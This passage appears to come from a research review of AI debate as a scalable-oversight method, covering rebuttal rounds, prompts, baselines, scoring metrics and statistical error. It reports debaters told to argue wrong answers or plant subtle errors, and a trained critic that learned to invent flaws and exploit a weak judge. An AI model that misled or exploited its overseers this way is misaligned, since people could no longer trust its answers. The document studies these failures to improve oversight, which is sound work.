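Kenton and colleagues shortened their debates from three rounds to one, again with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters, and found no significant effect on the judges' accuracy. Because the debaters took their turns simultaneously, the one-round debates contained no rebuttals. The tasks included GPQA, mathematics and logic as well as reading comprehension, so this is the most direct evidence on science questions. The experiment could still have missed a modest benefit on any one task, because each task had 128 questions, which gives a 95% margin of error of roughly eight points at an accuracy of about 60%.

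Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds between two copies of GPT-4-Turbo on 400 QuALITY questions. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy as a judge held up in longer debates, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell significantly after the second round.

Another of their measurements seems to conflict with this. To choose among candidate arguments, they had GPT-4-Turbo rate how convincing each would be if the opponent replied with only a stock sentence. Over successive rounds, the ratings rose for the correct side and fell for the wrong one. Later rounds may have made the judge more confident in verdicts it would have reached anyway, which would change the ratings but not the accuracy.

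People may use later rounds differently. Of the 21 human judges in the same study, 16 filled in a questionnaire partway through. None said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said more than three rounds would be useful. These answers show only what the judges believed, since Khan and colleagues did not vary the number of rounds for people.

Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with openings-only debates in their proposer-critic format. In an openings-only debate, the judge sees the proposer's solution and the critic's assessment, and a full debate adds two rounds of simultaneous rebuttals. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added competition mathematics to their earlier programming problems and abstract puzzles. The scores below are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions.

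| Task | Debaters | Judge | Full debate | Openings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.690 | 0.709 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.746 | 0.727 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.846 |
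| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 |

Full debate scored higher than openings alone in four rows and lower in the other four. In the three programming and puzzle pairings where debate beat consultancy, judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 94% to 99% of problems. On programming problems with the larger Qwen models, a full debate cost about 5.9 cents, compared with 2.1 cents for the openings alone.

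Criticism may still help despite these results, because even an openings-only debate includes one reply, the assessment that the critic writes after reading the solution. Elasky and colleagues found that this first reply accounted for all of debate's advantage over consultancy and that further exchanges added nothing. In the comparison by Kenton and colleagues, however, even the first exchange of criticism made no measurable difference.

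### Questions from the judge

In debates on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues let the judge comment after each round, which could help steer the debaters toward whatever was still unclear. Human judges were exactly as accurate as when they only read the debate, which surprised the researchers. In the debates with model judges, GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions, and every model that then gave a verdict was less accurate than it had been without the questions. Kenton and colleagues left judge questions out of their debates because of these results. Elasky and colleagues did the same after preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B showed no significant effect.

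Khan and colleagues reviewed the debates that people had judged wrongly and found that an unanswered concern had contributed to only 5% of the errors, so debaters ignoring the questions does not seem to be the main reason. A judge who has not read the story may not know what to ask. On a science question, the judge can at least see which step the debaters dispute. After round two of the fermion debate, for example, a judge could ask both sides to write out all three triplet states, and Bob would have trouble doing so without exposing his error. None of these teams tested judge questions on science problems.

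### Why rebuttals have added so little

This may be partly because the openings already contain the decisive evidence. Kenton and colleagues suggested this explanation for QuALITY, where a well-chosen quotation can settle the question. The same could be true of many science questions. Alice's opening in the fermion debate is a complete proof, so the rebuttals help only a judge who didn't understand it well enough to see how it conflicts with Bob's argument.

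The models in these experiments were not trained to win debates, and they may also use their later turns badly. Khan and colleagues found that debaters, especially weaker ones, often repeated quotes instead of presenting new ones. In 26% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the correct debater had not responded adequately to its opponent.

Elasky and colleagues describe two critics that repeated a mistake after the proposer had corrected it. One critic misread a 6 in a puzzle grid as a 7. The proposer quoted the grid again, but the critic still claimed the number was a 7. The other critic traced a correct program by hand and left out a step that lowers a counter. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic presented the same trace again. Elasky and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

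Repetition cannot be the whole explanation, because judges also failed to use some good rebuttals. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had given the wrong verdict. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. Elasky and colleagues describe a similar case in which a critic pointed out that a program fails when its input is zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly replied that the program handles zero separately and approved it with 99% confidence. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* offers a related explanation for its own results, that weak judges find it harder to decide between two sophisticated opposing arguments than to check a conclusion both models have reached step by step.

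Rebuttals can also change verdicts without making them more accurate. When Qwen3-4B judged programming problems, adding rebuttals changed 104 of 988 verdicts from rejection to approval and 28 from approval to rejection. The error rate changed by only 0.2 percentage points, because the new verdicts were wrong about as often as the ones they replaced.

An honest rebuttal corrects a verdict only if the judge was wrong after the opening, the rebuttal exposes the error, and the judge recognises this. Suppose judges are wrong after 30% of openings, honest rebuttals expose the error in half of those cases, and judges then correct their verdict a third of the time. Accuracy would rise by 0.30 × 1/2 × 1/3, or five percentage points, before subtracting the correct verdicts that dishonest rebuttals overturn. Kenton and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of that size on GPQA alone.

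To find out whether the debaters or the judges are at fault, an experimenter could show the same GPQA transcripts to a specialist and to the weak judge. The specialist would mark each debate in which a rebuttal exposed the decisive error. If few debates were marked, the debaters would need to improve. If many were marked and the weak judge still chose the wrong answer in them, adding rounds would not help until the judge improved.

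## Prompts and reasoning instructions for debaters and judges

In most of these experiments, the debaters and judges are general-purpose language models with no training in debate. Their only instructions for the debate come from a prompt, the text that the experimenter's program sends to the model before each turn. Rewording the prompt is the simplest way to get better rebuttals and verdicts, but it can also easily change a result by accident.

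### The parts of a debater prompt

Khan and colleagues wrote prompts for reading comprehension, and Kenton and colleagues adapted them in 2024 for GPQA and other tasks. A program builds each prompt from fixed text with slots for the debater's name, the question, the two answers and the transcript. The invented template below has the same parts and is for Bob's second turn in the fermion debate, where he defends the wrong answer.

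| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Role | You are Bob, a physicist debating a physics question with Alice. |
| Rules of the game | Each of you speaks three times and must keep to your own answer. A judge who knows less physics than you will read the arguments and pick an answer. Try to get yours picked. |
| Question and assigned answer | Two identical, non-interacting spin-1/2 fermions share a one-dimensional box in the triplet state. What is their lowest total energy? You defend 2E₁. Alice defends 5E₁. |
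| Transcript so far | (The program inserts both openings here, without the private reasoning.) |
| Instructions for this round | Find the step that Alice's answer depends on most, and show the judge what is wrong with it. |
| Word limit | Use at most 150 words for your argument. Your reasoning does not count. |
| Output format | Under "Reasoning", work out what to say. Nobody else in the debate will see this. Under "Argument", write the text for the judge. |

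Alice's prompt is the same with the names and answers swapped. Bob's prompt doesn't reveal that 2E₁ is wrong, but the instruction for this round is written as if Alice has made a mistake. Since she hasn't, Bob can follow it only by attacking a correct step.

The 2024 template for tasks like GPQA also includes instructions to use a scholarly but assertive tone and to omit a closing summary, which would use up words. It contains the sentence "You have confirmed that you will argue" for the assigned answer, although the model has confirmed nothing. The wording is probably meant to discourage concessions. Debaters also receive a list of judging criteria, with credit for new arguments and for exposing misleading claims, and deductions for repetition. The judge does not receive this list and is only asked which debater is correct.

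On tasks without a source text, Kenton and colleagues reminded consultants not to concede and told them that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty," but their debater prompt has neither instruction. This difference could have made consultants defend wrong answers more forcefully, which would have lowered the judge's accuracy in consultancy and made debate look better by comparison.

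Adapting prompts from one task to another can also leave in instructions that no longer apply. The debater prompt for tasks without a source text still includes a length estimate for a paragraph plus "one passage", though debaters on these tasks have no passages to quote. The judge prompt for consultancy still contains a warning about unverified quotes. These instructions may be harmless, but Khan and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt could have unexpected effects, and that some changes worked for Claude models but not for GPT models. They recommended testing every change on each model family.

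Adding examples of past debates to the debater's prompt helped little. In a reading-comprehension tournament, eight examples, each labeled with the winner, made Claude 2.1 slightly more persuasive, but 32 made it less persuasive than with none.

### Word limits

Model judges tend to prefer longer arguments. Khan and colleagues asked Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words and had GPT-4-Turbo judge the debates. The debaters' ratings rose with the requested length. Without a word limit, an experimenter cannot easily tell whether a new prompt has produced better arguments or only longer ones.

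A word limit can also equalise how much the judge reads under different protocols. Khan and colleagues allowed each debater 150 words per round and a consultant 300, so either transcript could contain up to 900 words of argument over three rounds. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues set 150 words per turn for both roles, so their judges could read up to 900 words of argument in a debate but only 450 in a consultancy, where they could also ask questions.

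Models do not follow word limits exactly. Claude sometimes exceeded the requested length by 70 words. Khan and colleagues therefore asked for 100 words and discarded arguments under 70 or over 150 words. Kenton and colleagues (2024) stated the limit in the prompt.

Short arguments may work less well for science questions than for reading comprehension. A debater who spends 30 words on each step of a five-step mechanism reaches a 150-word limit before addressing the opponent's claims. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to debate mathematics problems by rewarding it according to another model's verdicts. They limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, and acknowledged that such limits could prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Human judges may also want more detail than model judges need.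 Of the 16 human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' questionnaire, nine said that longer debate arguments were easier to judge.

### Private reasoning

A language model writes its reply from beginning to end and cannot go back to change an earlier sentence, so without private reasoning it must start arguing before it has solved the problem. If Alice can reason privately, she can work through the symmetry of the triplet state at length, then use her 150 words for an explanation that a novice can follow.

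The same space also helps a debater with the wrong answer. Bob can work out that the energy is 5E₁, anticipate Alice's objection, and look for a false claim that the judge will find hard to check. Kenton and colleagues prompted for this kind of planning in a stress test for the 2026 training study. They told Alice to solve the problem correctly in private, choose a subtle error, and check that the error changed the final answer before writing a solution for the judge.

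Hiding a debater's private notes from the judge removes evidence of what the debater believes. If Bob's notes said that 5E₁ was correct, a judge who could read them would not need the debate. In the stress test, Alice sometimes failed to hide her intentions and wrote that she was supposed to give a wrong answer. But private reasoning does not always include such an admission. Kenton and colleagues printed the notes from the 2024 debate about the cystic duct and the common bile duct. The debater with the false answer had written a three-point plan that contained the same bad inference as its argument and showed no sign of doubt.

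The debaters of 2024 reasoned before replying because their prompts asked them to, and they often wrote only a few lines. Many current models reason at length before every reply, whatever the prompt says. For these models, a separate "Reasoning" heading adds little, and the experimenter may not be able to read the reasoning that matters. Elasky and colleagues, for example, could not recover hidden reasoning when the service running their gpt-oss models did not return it.

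Long reasoning also makes the capability gap harder to define, because the gap depends on how long each model may reason as well as on which models the experimenter chooses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) described another team's debate experiment that capped the debaters' reasoning at 768 tokens. They regarded the cap as an artificial way to weaken debaters that were already close to the maximum score on the task. A GPQA experiment should therefore report the reasoning limits for the debaters and the judge, since the same pair of models could have very different gaps under different limits.

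### What to ask of a critic

In proposer-critic debate, the experimenter has to decide what the critic should do when it finds nothing wrong. Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts in their 2026 study. In the first, the critic was an "Honest Broker" whose main duty was to the truth. It had to identify the one error that changed the answer, or confirm that the solution was correct if it was.

The second prompt called for the strongest evidence against the solution, not for invented flaws. If the critic found no flaws, it was supposed to point the judge to the part that most needed checking and avoid suggesting that the solution was correct, since the critic might have missed something.

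These prompts give the judge different kinds of information. An honest broker's approval, like a debater's concession, shows only what the model believes, so a judge who relies on it is trusting one of the models it is supposed to oversee. A critic that objects to every solution gives the judge no information simply by objecting, so the judge has to examine the objection itself. This is safer if the critic is dishonest, but a weak judge may reject correct answers because of objections it cannot assess.

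Training removed the difference in the critic's behaviour under the two prompts. The critic earned a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution, even if the solution was correct. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and it had learned to attack and nitpick under either prompt. The study's headline figure for debate pools one run using the second prompt with three using the first, so it cannot be used to tell whether either prompt led to higher accuracy.

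Training seems to remove a prompted behaviour only if that behaviour loses debates. In another stress test, the researchers used a weakened judge and told the critic to mislead it. The critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training because the judge kept accepting them. But when the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, Alice learned to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

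Most GPQA debates involve no such training, so a critic's instructions probably matter more there. Elasky and colleagues told their critic to agree with any reasonable solution, even if it would have solved the problem differently, and warned that it would lose if it objected to a correct one. On code and visual puzzles, the critics approved a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of debates and objected to a correct one in about 1% to 11%. Wrongful approval was the more common error for every pair of models. The prompt's wording may have contributed, but they did not compare it with a more adversarial one.

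The judge also needs an accurate description of the critic's task. In the 2026 training study, the judge's prompt included a warning that Bob had been instructed to find flaws even in correct solutions. The honest-broker prompt contained no such instruction, although the warning became a fair description of Bob's behavior after training.

### Asking judges to reason

A judge prompt contains the question, the two answers, the transcript and a request for a verdict. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also told the judge that the order of the answers was random and should not influence its choice. By default, they asked the judge for its answer alone. In a separate test, they used chain-of-thought prompting, which asked the judge to explain its reasoning and weigh the strengths and weaknesses of the debaters' arguments before answering.

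To their surprise, chain of thought either made no significant difference or made the judges less accurate. They suggested that a weak judge that works through the problem may disregard the debaters' reasoning, which could be better than its own. In the fermion debate, for instance, a judge that starts from the rule that a level holds two electrons might reach 2E₁ without accounting for Alice's distinction between the singlet and the triplet. If this explanation is right, chain of thought should reduce accuracy more in debate than in direct question answering, where there are no arguments to disregard.

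A reading-comprehension experiment by Khan and colleagues also suggests that weak judges reasoned badly. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people. Its accuracy rose when it learned to give only the correct answer, but fell when it learned to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

Worked examples gave mixed results. Kenton and colleagues (2024) put six judged examples in the prompt and found no significant improvement. On reading comprehension, Khan and colleagues found that two to four examples raised GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by about six percentage points, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell as they added more. Any benefit levelled off or reversed after four, so six may have been too many. The examples may also have been more useful in reading comprehension, where they can show a judge how to weigh verified quotations, which GPQA debates without an article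 lack.

Long prompts can also be a problem. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in the 2024 study, failed to give usable verdicts on debates from GPQA-Extractive and two other datasets when its prompt included six examples. The researchers suspected that the prompt was too long for it.

These results come from judges that predate today's reasoning models. The 2026 training study used a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and asked it to think step by step in detail. In one set of runs, Kenton and colleagues disabled the judge's chain of thought and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, and its verdicts became much less reliable as training went on. This suggests that reasoning helps newer judges, but the runs changed both reasoning and reply length, and the task was mathematics. Unlike the 2024 judges, this judge also faced debaters that were learning to exploit it.

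A judge instructed to check an argument may not do so. Elasky and colleagues told their judges to trace each program themselves, then had Claude Opus review a sample of the verdicts. When the judge gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. It tended to summarise the arguments instead when a critic was present.

Other judges checked too eagerly. In one debate about a correct program, the proposer and critic both described the code accurately, but the judge rejected the program because of a bug that would occur if a variable equalled −1, a case the line above had ruled out.

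Elasky and colleagues suggested asking the judge, before it gives a verdict, to compare the two sides' accounts of the problem or to name the check that would best distinguish them. They based this suggestion on reading transcripts and did not test it.

### How much wording can change a result

Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler judge prompt on programming problems because of errors like the imaginary bug. The original prompt instructed the judge to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, reject a solution only if there was a concrete failing input, and lean toward approval when in doubt. The simpler prompt omitted all four. The researchers reran only the judge on the saved debates and consultancies, so any change in the scores came from the verdicts.

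The table gives the results for debaters built on Qwen3.5-122B, with macro-F1 as the score.

| Judge | Judge prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

With the smaller judge, the simpler prompt removed almost half of debate's gain over consultancy, because consultancy improved by about eight points while debate did not get worse. Elasky and colleagues concluded that the sceptical instructions had led the smaller judge to reject correct solutions when it had only the proposer's argument. A critic's assessment made the judge less dependent on those instructions. The researchers treated 7.3 points as the more trustworthy estimate of debate's gain for this pair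 of models.

The larger judge was much less sensitive to the wording. Its gain of 1.9 points under the simpler prompt was not statistically significant.

The simpler prompt was not better for every judge. With gpt-oss-20B, it lowered the debate score from 0.787 to 0.732 and the consultancy score from 0.777 to 0.753, though the consultancy drop could be due to chance. Part of the loss came from formatting errors. The share of debate verdicts that the program could read fell from over 99% to 87%, apparently because the longer instructions had also helped this judge format its replies.

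### Comparing studies with different prompts

If one study finds that debate beats consultancy by 14 points and another by 7, the difference may come entirely from the judge prompt. The gain is especially sensitive to the prompt because it is the difference between two scores, and a poor prompt can lower one without affecting the other. The separate scores for each protocol are more informative. In the table above, debate scored about the same in all four rows, and almost all the variation was in the baseline.

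Comparing protocols with the same prompt can still be unfair, since the original Qwen prompt put consultancy at a disadvantage. Using the same prompt for every judge can also mislead, as the gpt-oss results show. It would be fairer to try several prompts for each judge, choose the best one for each protocol on one set of questions, and report the scores on another. Prompts for the direct question answering baseline should be chosen the same way, or a gain for debate may only reflect the extra effort that went into the debate prompts.

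Elasky and colleagues measured this sensitivity on about 975 programming problems, and the effect on science questions could be larger or smaller. It would be hard to detect in a GPQA experiment with 128 questions, where a seven-point shift from wording alone could be mistaken for noise or for a real difference between protocols. Checking for it by rerunning the judge on saved transcripts with a second prompt takes little compute, because the debates do not have to be run again.

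## How to measure whether a debate helped

The gain from debate is the difference between the score with debate and a baseline score, so it depends on both. A judge who is right 70% of the time after reading debates could be ten points above one baseline and ten points below another. Experimenters can choose from five comparisons.

| Comparison | What the judge receives | What the difference from debate measures |
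|---|---|---|
| Direct question answering | The question and the possible answers | All the help that the debaters gave |
| Consultancy | One argument for an assigned answer, wrong half the time | The value of hearing an opponent |
| Open consultancy | One argument for the answer the consultant prefers | The value of an opponent when the model already picks its own answer |
| Double consultancy | Two arguments for different answers, written separately | The value of letting the debaters reply to each other |
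| The debater's own accuracy | Nothing, because the debater answers alone | How much of the debater's knowledge fails to reach the judge |

Khan and colleagues recommended choosing the baseline according to the kind of gap between the debaters and the judge. For a capability gap, they recommended comparing debate with the judge's best unaided score, including with worked examples or chain-of-thought reasoning. For an information gap, where an unaided judge can do little but guess, they recommended consultancy. A GPQA experiment without an article involves a capability gap, so reporting only a win over consultancy omits the harder comparison with the judge's best unaided score.

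Double consultancy also controls for the amount of computation. A debate uses two models where consultancy uses one, so Elasky and colleagues ran preliminary tests of whether adding a second, independent consultant, to match the computation used for answers, would close the gap between debate and consultancy.

The debater's accuracy when answering alone is a practical ceiling on the judge's accuracy after a debate, though not a strict one, because a debater assigned the correct answer may find a proof it missed on its own. If the judge scores below that ceiling, anyone willing to trust the debater would do better to ask it directly, but the purpose of oversight is to avoid having to trust the debater.

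### Why beating consultancy proves little

A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50% in assigned consultancy, because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. If the consultant picks its own answer, the same judge can score higher without judging any better, because the judge's score then equals the consultant's accuracy. That accuracy was 84% on the tasks without a source text in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues.

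The same thing happens with less credulous judges. Let t be the share of correct arguments that a judge accepts, f the share of wrong arguments it accepts, and p the share of questions on which the consultant prefers the correct answer. The judge's accuracy is then:

- assigned consultancy: ½t + ½(1 − f)
- open consultancy: pt + (1 − p)(1 − f)

A judge that accepts 90% of correct arguments and 70% of wrong ones scores 60% in assigned consultancy. In open consultancy, it scores 80% if the consultant argues for the correct answer 84% of the time (p = 84%). A debate protocol that brought this judge to 70% would therefore be ten points above assigned consultancy but ten points below open consultancy.

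The calculation assumes that wrong arguments are equally persuasive in both formats, but Kenton and colleagues found that judges resisted wrong arguments less often in open consultancy. Raising f to 80% for open consultancy lowers its score only to 79%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

### The case for open consultancy

Roger (2024) argued in *Open consultancy* that researchers should use open consultancy, where the expert chooses which side to argue, instead of the version where the side is assigned. Roger also argued that they should check that any debate protocol improves on open consultancy. Roger described both versions as ways to train an untrusted expert. The expert argues for a side, a non-expert estimates the probability that the side is correct, and that estimate becomes the expert's reward. After training, the side an open consultant chooses is the final answer, with no further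 judging.

If the expert's best case for the correct answer is more convincing to the non-expert than its best case for the incorrect one, and the expert knows this, it earns more by arguing for the correct answer, even if it would rather mislead. Assigned consultancy needs the same condition to beat chance. To be right every time, it also needs a non-expert who knows how convincing a correct argument should be. If the two cases are equally convincing, a hostile expert can argue for the wrong answer without earning less, while assigned consultancy is still right half the time. Roger's reply was that anyone who knew the cases were equally convincing should pick an answer at random instead of consulting an AI.

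Roger also described cases in which open consultancy beats debate. In one, the convincingness of each argument varies randomly around an average that is slightly higher for correct answers. If the averages are 0.1 standard deviations above and below zero, the correct argument is more convincing in only 56% of debates. A consultant that cannot predict the random part does best by always choosing the side with the higher average, so it is always right. This assumes that an argument is equally convincing alone and next to its rival, an assumption Roger called somewhat unrealistic.

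One commenter on Roger's post objected to that assumption. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that √3 is rational or an equally plausible one that it is irrational, but a judge who sees both can compare them. The commenter also saw no reason to expect c₁ to exceed c₀ when a non-expert hears only one side. In the fermion debate, for example, Bob's wrong answer is the one that sounds familiar, so a consultant rewarded for convincing novices might learn to defend it.

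Another commenter, who had worked on earlier consultancy experiments, defended the 50/50 assignment. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it without supervising anything. Starting every protocol at 50% makes it easier to see how much each one informs the judge. The commenter thought the fair comparison for open consultancy was a debate in which the model also chooses its answer. Roger accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work.

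As a baseline, assigned consultancy tests whether an opponent helps a judge tell true arguments from false ones, while open consultancy tests whether debate is worth using at all. Roger gave a probability of 0.5 that a trained open consultant, allowed to reason before choosing a side, would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on GPQA. The open consultancies run by Kenton and colleagues (2024) and by Elasky and colleagues do not test this prediction because they used untrained consultants and took the judge's verdict as the result.

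### Accuracy and its parts

Judge accuracy is the number of correct verdicts divided by the number of questions. For assigned consultancy, Khan and colleagues ran each question twice, once with the consultant on each side, and averaged the two accuracies.

When a model chooses its own answer, overall accuracy combines two different skills:

accuracy = p × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the model is wrong)

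The credulous judge scores 100% on the first part and 0% on the second, which only separate reporting exposes.

In proposer-critic debate, the judge approves or rejects one proposed answer, so its verdicts fall into four groups: correct answers it approves (true positives, TP), correct answers it rejects (false negatives, FN), wrong answers it rejects (true negatives, TN) and wrong answers it approves (false positives, FP). Two measures each summarise all four groups in one number.

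Macro-F1, which Elasky and colleagues used, is the average of two F1 scores, one for each kind of answer:

- F1 for correct answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

This differs slightly from averaging the judge's accuracy on correct and wrong answers, because both kinds of error lower both F1 scores.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

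MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge, about 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and negative for one that is wrong more often than chance. In their 2026 study of training on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues treated a falling MCC as the sign that the model was learning to exploit its judge.

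Accuracy alone is not enough to measure whether a debate helped. In a hypothetical example, two judges each assess 100 proposed answers, of which 84 are correct. One judge approves all of them. The other approves 72 of the correct answers and rejects 12 of the 16 wrong ones. Both judges are 84% accurate, but only the second rejects any wrong answers.

| Judge | TP | FN | TN | FP | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | MCC |
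|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 84 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84% | 0.46 | 0 |
| Checks each answer | 72 | 12 | 12 | 4 | 84% | 0.75 | 0.52 |

(The MCC formula gives zero divided by zero for the first judge, which by convention counts as 0.)

### Ratings of persuasiveness

An Elo rating measures how often a debater wins, whether or not it is right, so it requires no answer key. Khan and colleagues fitted ratings so that the expected share of wins for debater 1 against debater 2 is:

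1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

With an Elo divisor of 400, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of debates. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used 500, which lowers that figure to 61%, so ratings from the two studies are not on the same scale.

Both teams also gave each model two ratings, one for debates in which it defended the correct answer and one for debates in which it defended the wrong answer. The first rating minus the second is the model's advantage from arguing for the truth. On the 400-point scale, an advantage of 100 points predicts that when two copies of the model debate each other, the judge will choose the correct answer about 64% of the time.

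Ratings also depend on the judge's preferences. Kenton and colleagues (2024) noticed that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5 lower than expected from its abilities, and suspected that the judges favored writing from their own model family. A rise in a debater's rating is good for oversight only if the judge's accuracy also rises.

### The share of the gap recovered

Performance gap recovered (PGR) places a protocol between a floor and a ceiling:

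PGR = (protocol score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Khan and colleagues used the accuracy of a judge without the story as the floor and the accuracy of a judge who could read it as the ceiling. They estimated that debate closed 60% of the gap. GPQA questions have no accompanying article, so the natural floor is accuracy from direct question answering, and the natural ceiling is the debater's own accuracy.

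A PGR is hard to interpret without the three scores behind it, because a small gain can look large when the gap between the baseline and the ceiling is small. In the 2026 training study, the model's accuracy at mathematics reached 72.6% when the judge saw only its solutions, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the rewards. Kenton and colleagues reported a PGR of 45%, a gain of 2.1 points out of a possible 4.7. The 77.3% ceiling came from a single training run. If it had been one point higher, the PGR would have been 37%, and if it had been one point lower, 57%.

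### How much a small benchmark can show

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. A score of s on n independent questions then has a standard error of √(s(1 − s)/n), and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The table gives the margins near 50% accuracy for the number of questions Kenton and colleagues (2024) sampled from each task and for the number in each of GPQA's three sets.

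| Questions | Margin for one score, in points | Margin for the difference between two separate scores, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (sample) | ±8.7 | ±12 |
| 198 (Diamond) | ±7.0 | ±10 |
| 448 (main) | ±4.6 | ±7 |
| 546 (extended) | ±4.2 | ±6 |

Reducing the margin of error on one score to three percentage points would take about 1,070 questions, nearly twice as many as GPQA has. The margin is wider for subsets of questions. If a debater is wrong on only seven Diamond questions, the margin of error on how often the judge catches its mistakes is roughly 37 points.

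The last column assumes that each protocol had its own set of questions. Experimenters normally use the same questions for both, so they can compare the verdicts question by question. The standard error of the average difference is then √(Var(d)/n), where n is the number of questions and d is 1 if only debate led to the right answer, −1 if only the baseline did, and 0 if both or neither did.

In a hypothetical experiment with 128 questions, a judge gets 64 right alone and 77 right after a debate, a gain of ten points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of error of 12 points, so the true gain could be zero. But if the debate corrected 20 wrong verdicts and made 7 correct ones wrong, a paired analysis gives a margin of only about 8 points, for an interval of 2 to 18. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.02, which is the probability that 27 fair coin flips would split at least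 as unevenly as the 27 changed verdicts.

Pairing helps here because the judge gave the same verdict with and without debate on most questions. If debate had corrected 40 verdicts and spoiled 27, the gain would still be ten points, but the paired margin would be 12 points. A debate report should therefore give the numbers of verdicts corrected and spoiled, so that readers can calculate the gain and its margin.

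Repeating each debate narrows the margin further. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to a model answering the same question differently each time. On a programming benchmark with 164 problems and accuracy near 50%, two models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging over many attempts. In a debate, the second kind of noise comes from both the debaters, who may argue differently each time, and the judge, who may rule differently. Rerunning the judge on a saved transcript averages out only the judge's noise.

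Judging 128 questions twice gives 256 verdicts, but these carry less information than verdicts on 256 different questions, because a hard question is usually hard both times. Kenton and colleagues (2024) averaged the two verdicts on each question before calculating their intervals. In their 2026 study they treated repeated attempts as independent, and acknowledged that this overstated their certainty. Miller found that ignoring this kind of grouping could make standard errors a third of their correct size. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing, which found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

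When a study tests many protocols, judges and tasks, about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance when there is no effect. Elasky and colleagues used the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. They also compared protocols only on questions for which every format produced a valid result.

### The order of the answers

Model judges tend to favour an answer because of its position. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest bias, and GPT-4-Base always chose answer A. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers swapped places, with more than 98% confidence both times.

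Suppose a judge automatically picks the first answer on 20% of questions and is right on 70% of the rest. It scores 76% if the correct answer always comes first, 56% if it always comes second and 66% if the order is random. Randomising the order stops the bias from favouring either answer on average. Judging every debate in both orders also averages 66%, but it reduces random variation in the score and shows which verdicts depend on the order.

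Khan and colleagues recommended judging each debate with the answers in both orders. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that this made no significant difference to average accuracy and reduced the variance only slightly, so they concluded that randomising the order was enough. Their single-order debates were already randomised, whereas those of Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first, so any preference for the first answer raised the score.

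Randomising the order is enough to measure average accuracy, though it does not recover the correct verdicts lost to position bias. Swapping the order is still worthwhile when the experimenter can reuse the transcript, because it then requires only one more verdict. It also shows whether position bias affects one protocol more than another. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were more biased by position in debate than in the other protocols.

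Newer judges are also swayed by the order of the responses, but less so. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked models to choose the better of two responses to an instruction, then swapped their order. The small Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict in 32% of cases, and four recent MiniMax models did so in 12% to 15%.

The software that runs a judge can also introduce position bias. In a separate experiment by Yang and colleagues, pairs of judges discussed their verdicts, and the program recorded "A" whenever it could not read a first-round verdict. Accuracy rose by as much as 32 points between the first round and the last. The team could not tell how much of the rise came from the discussion because they had not logged the unreadable replies.

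### Judges that remember the answers

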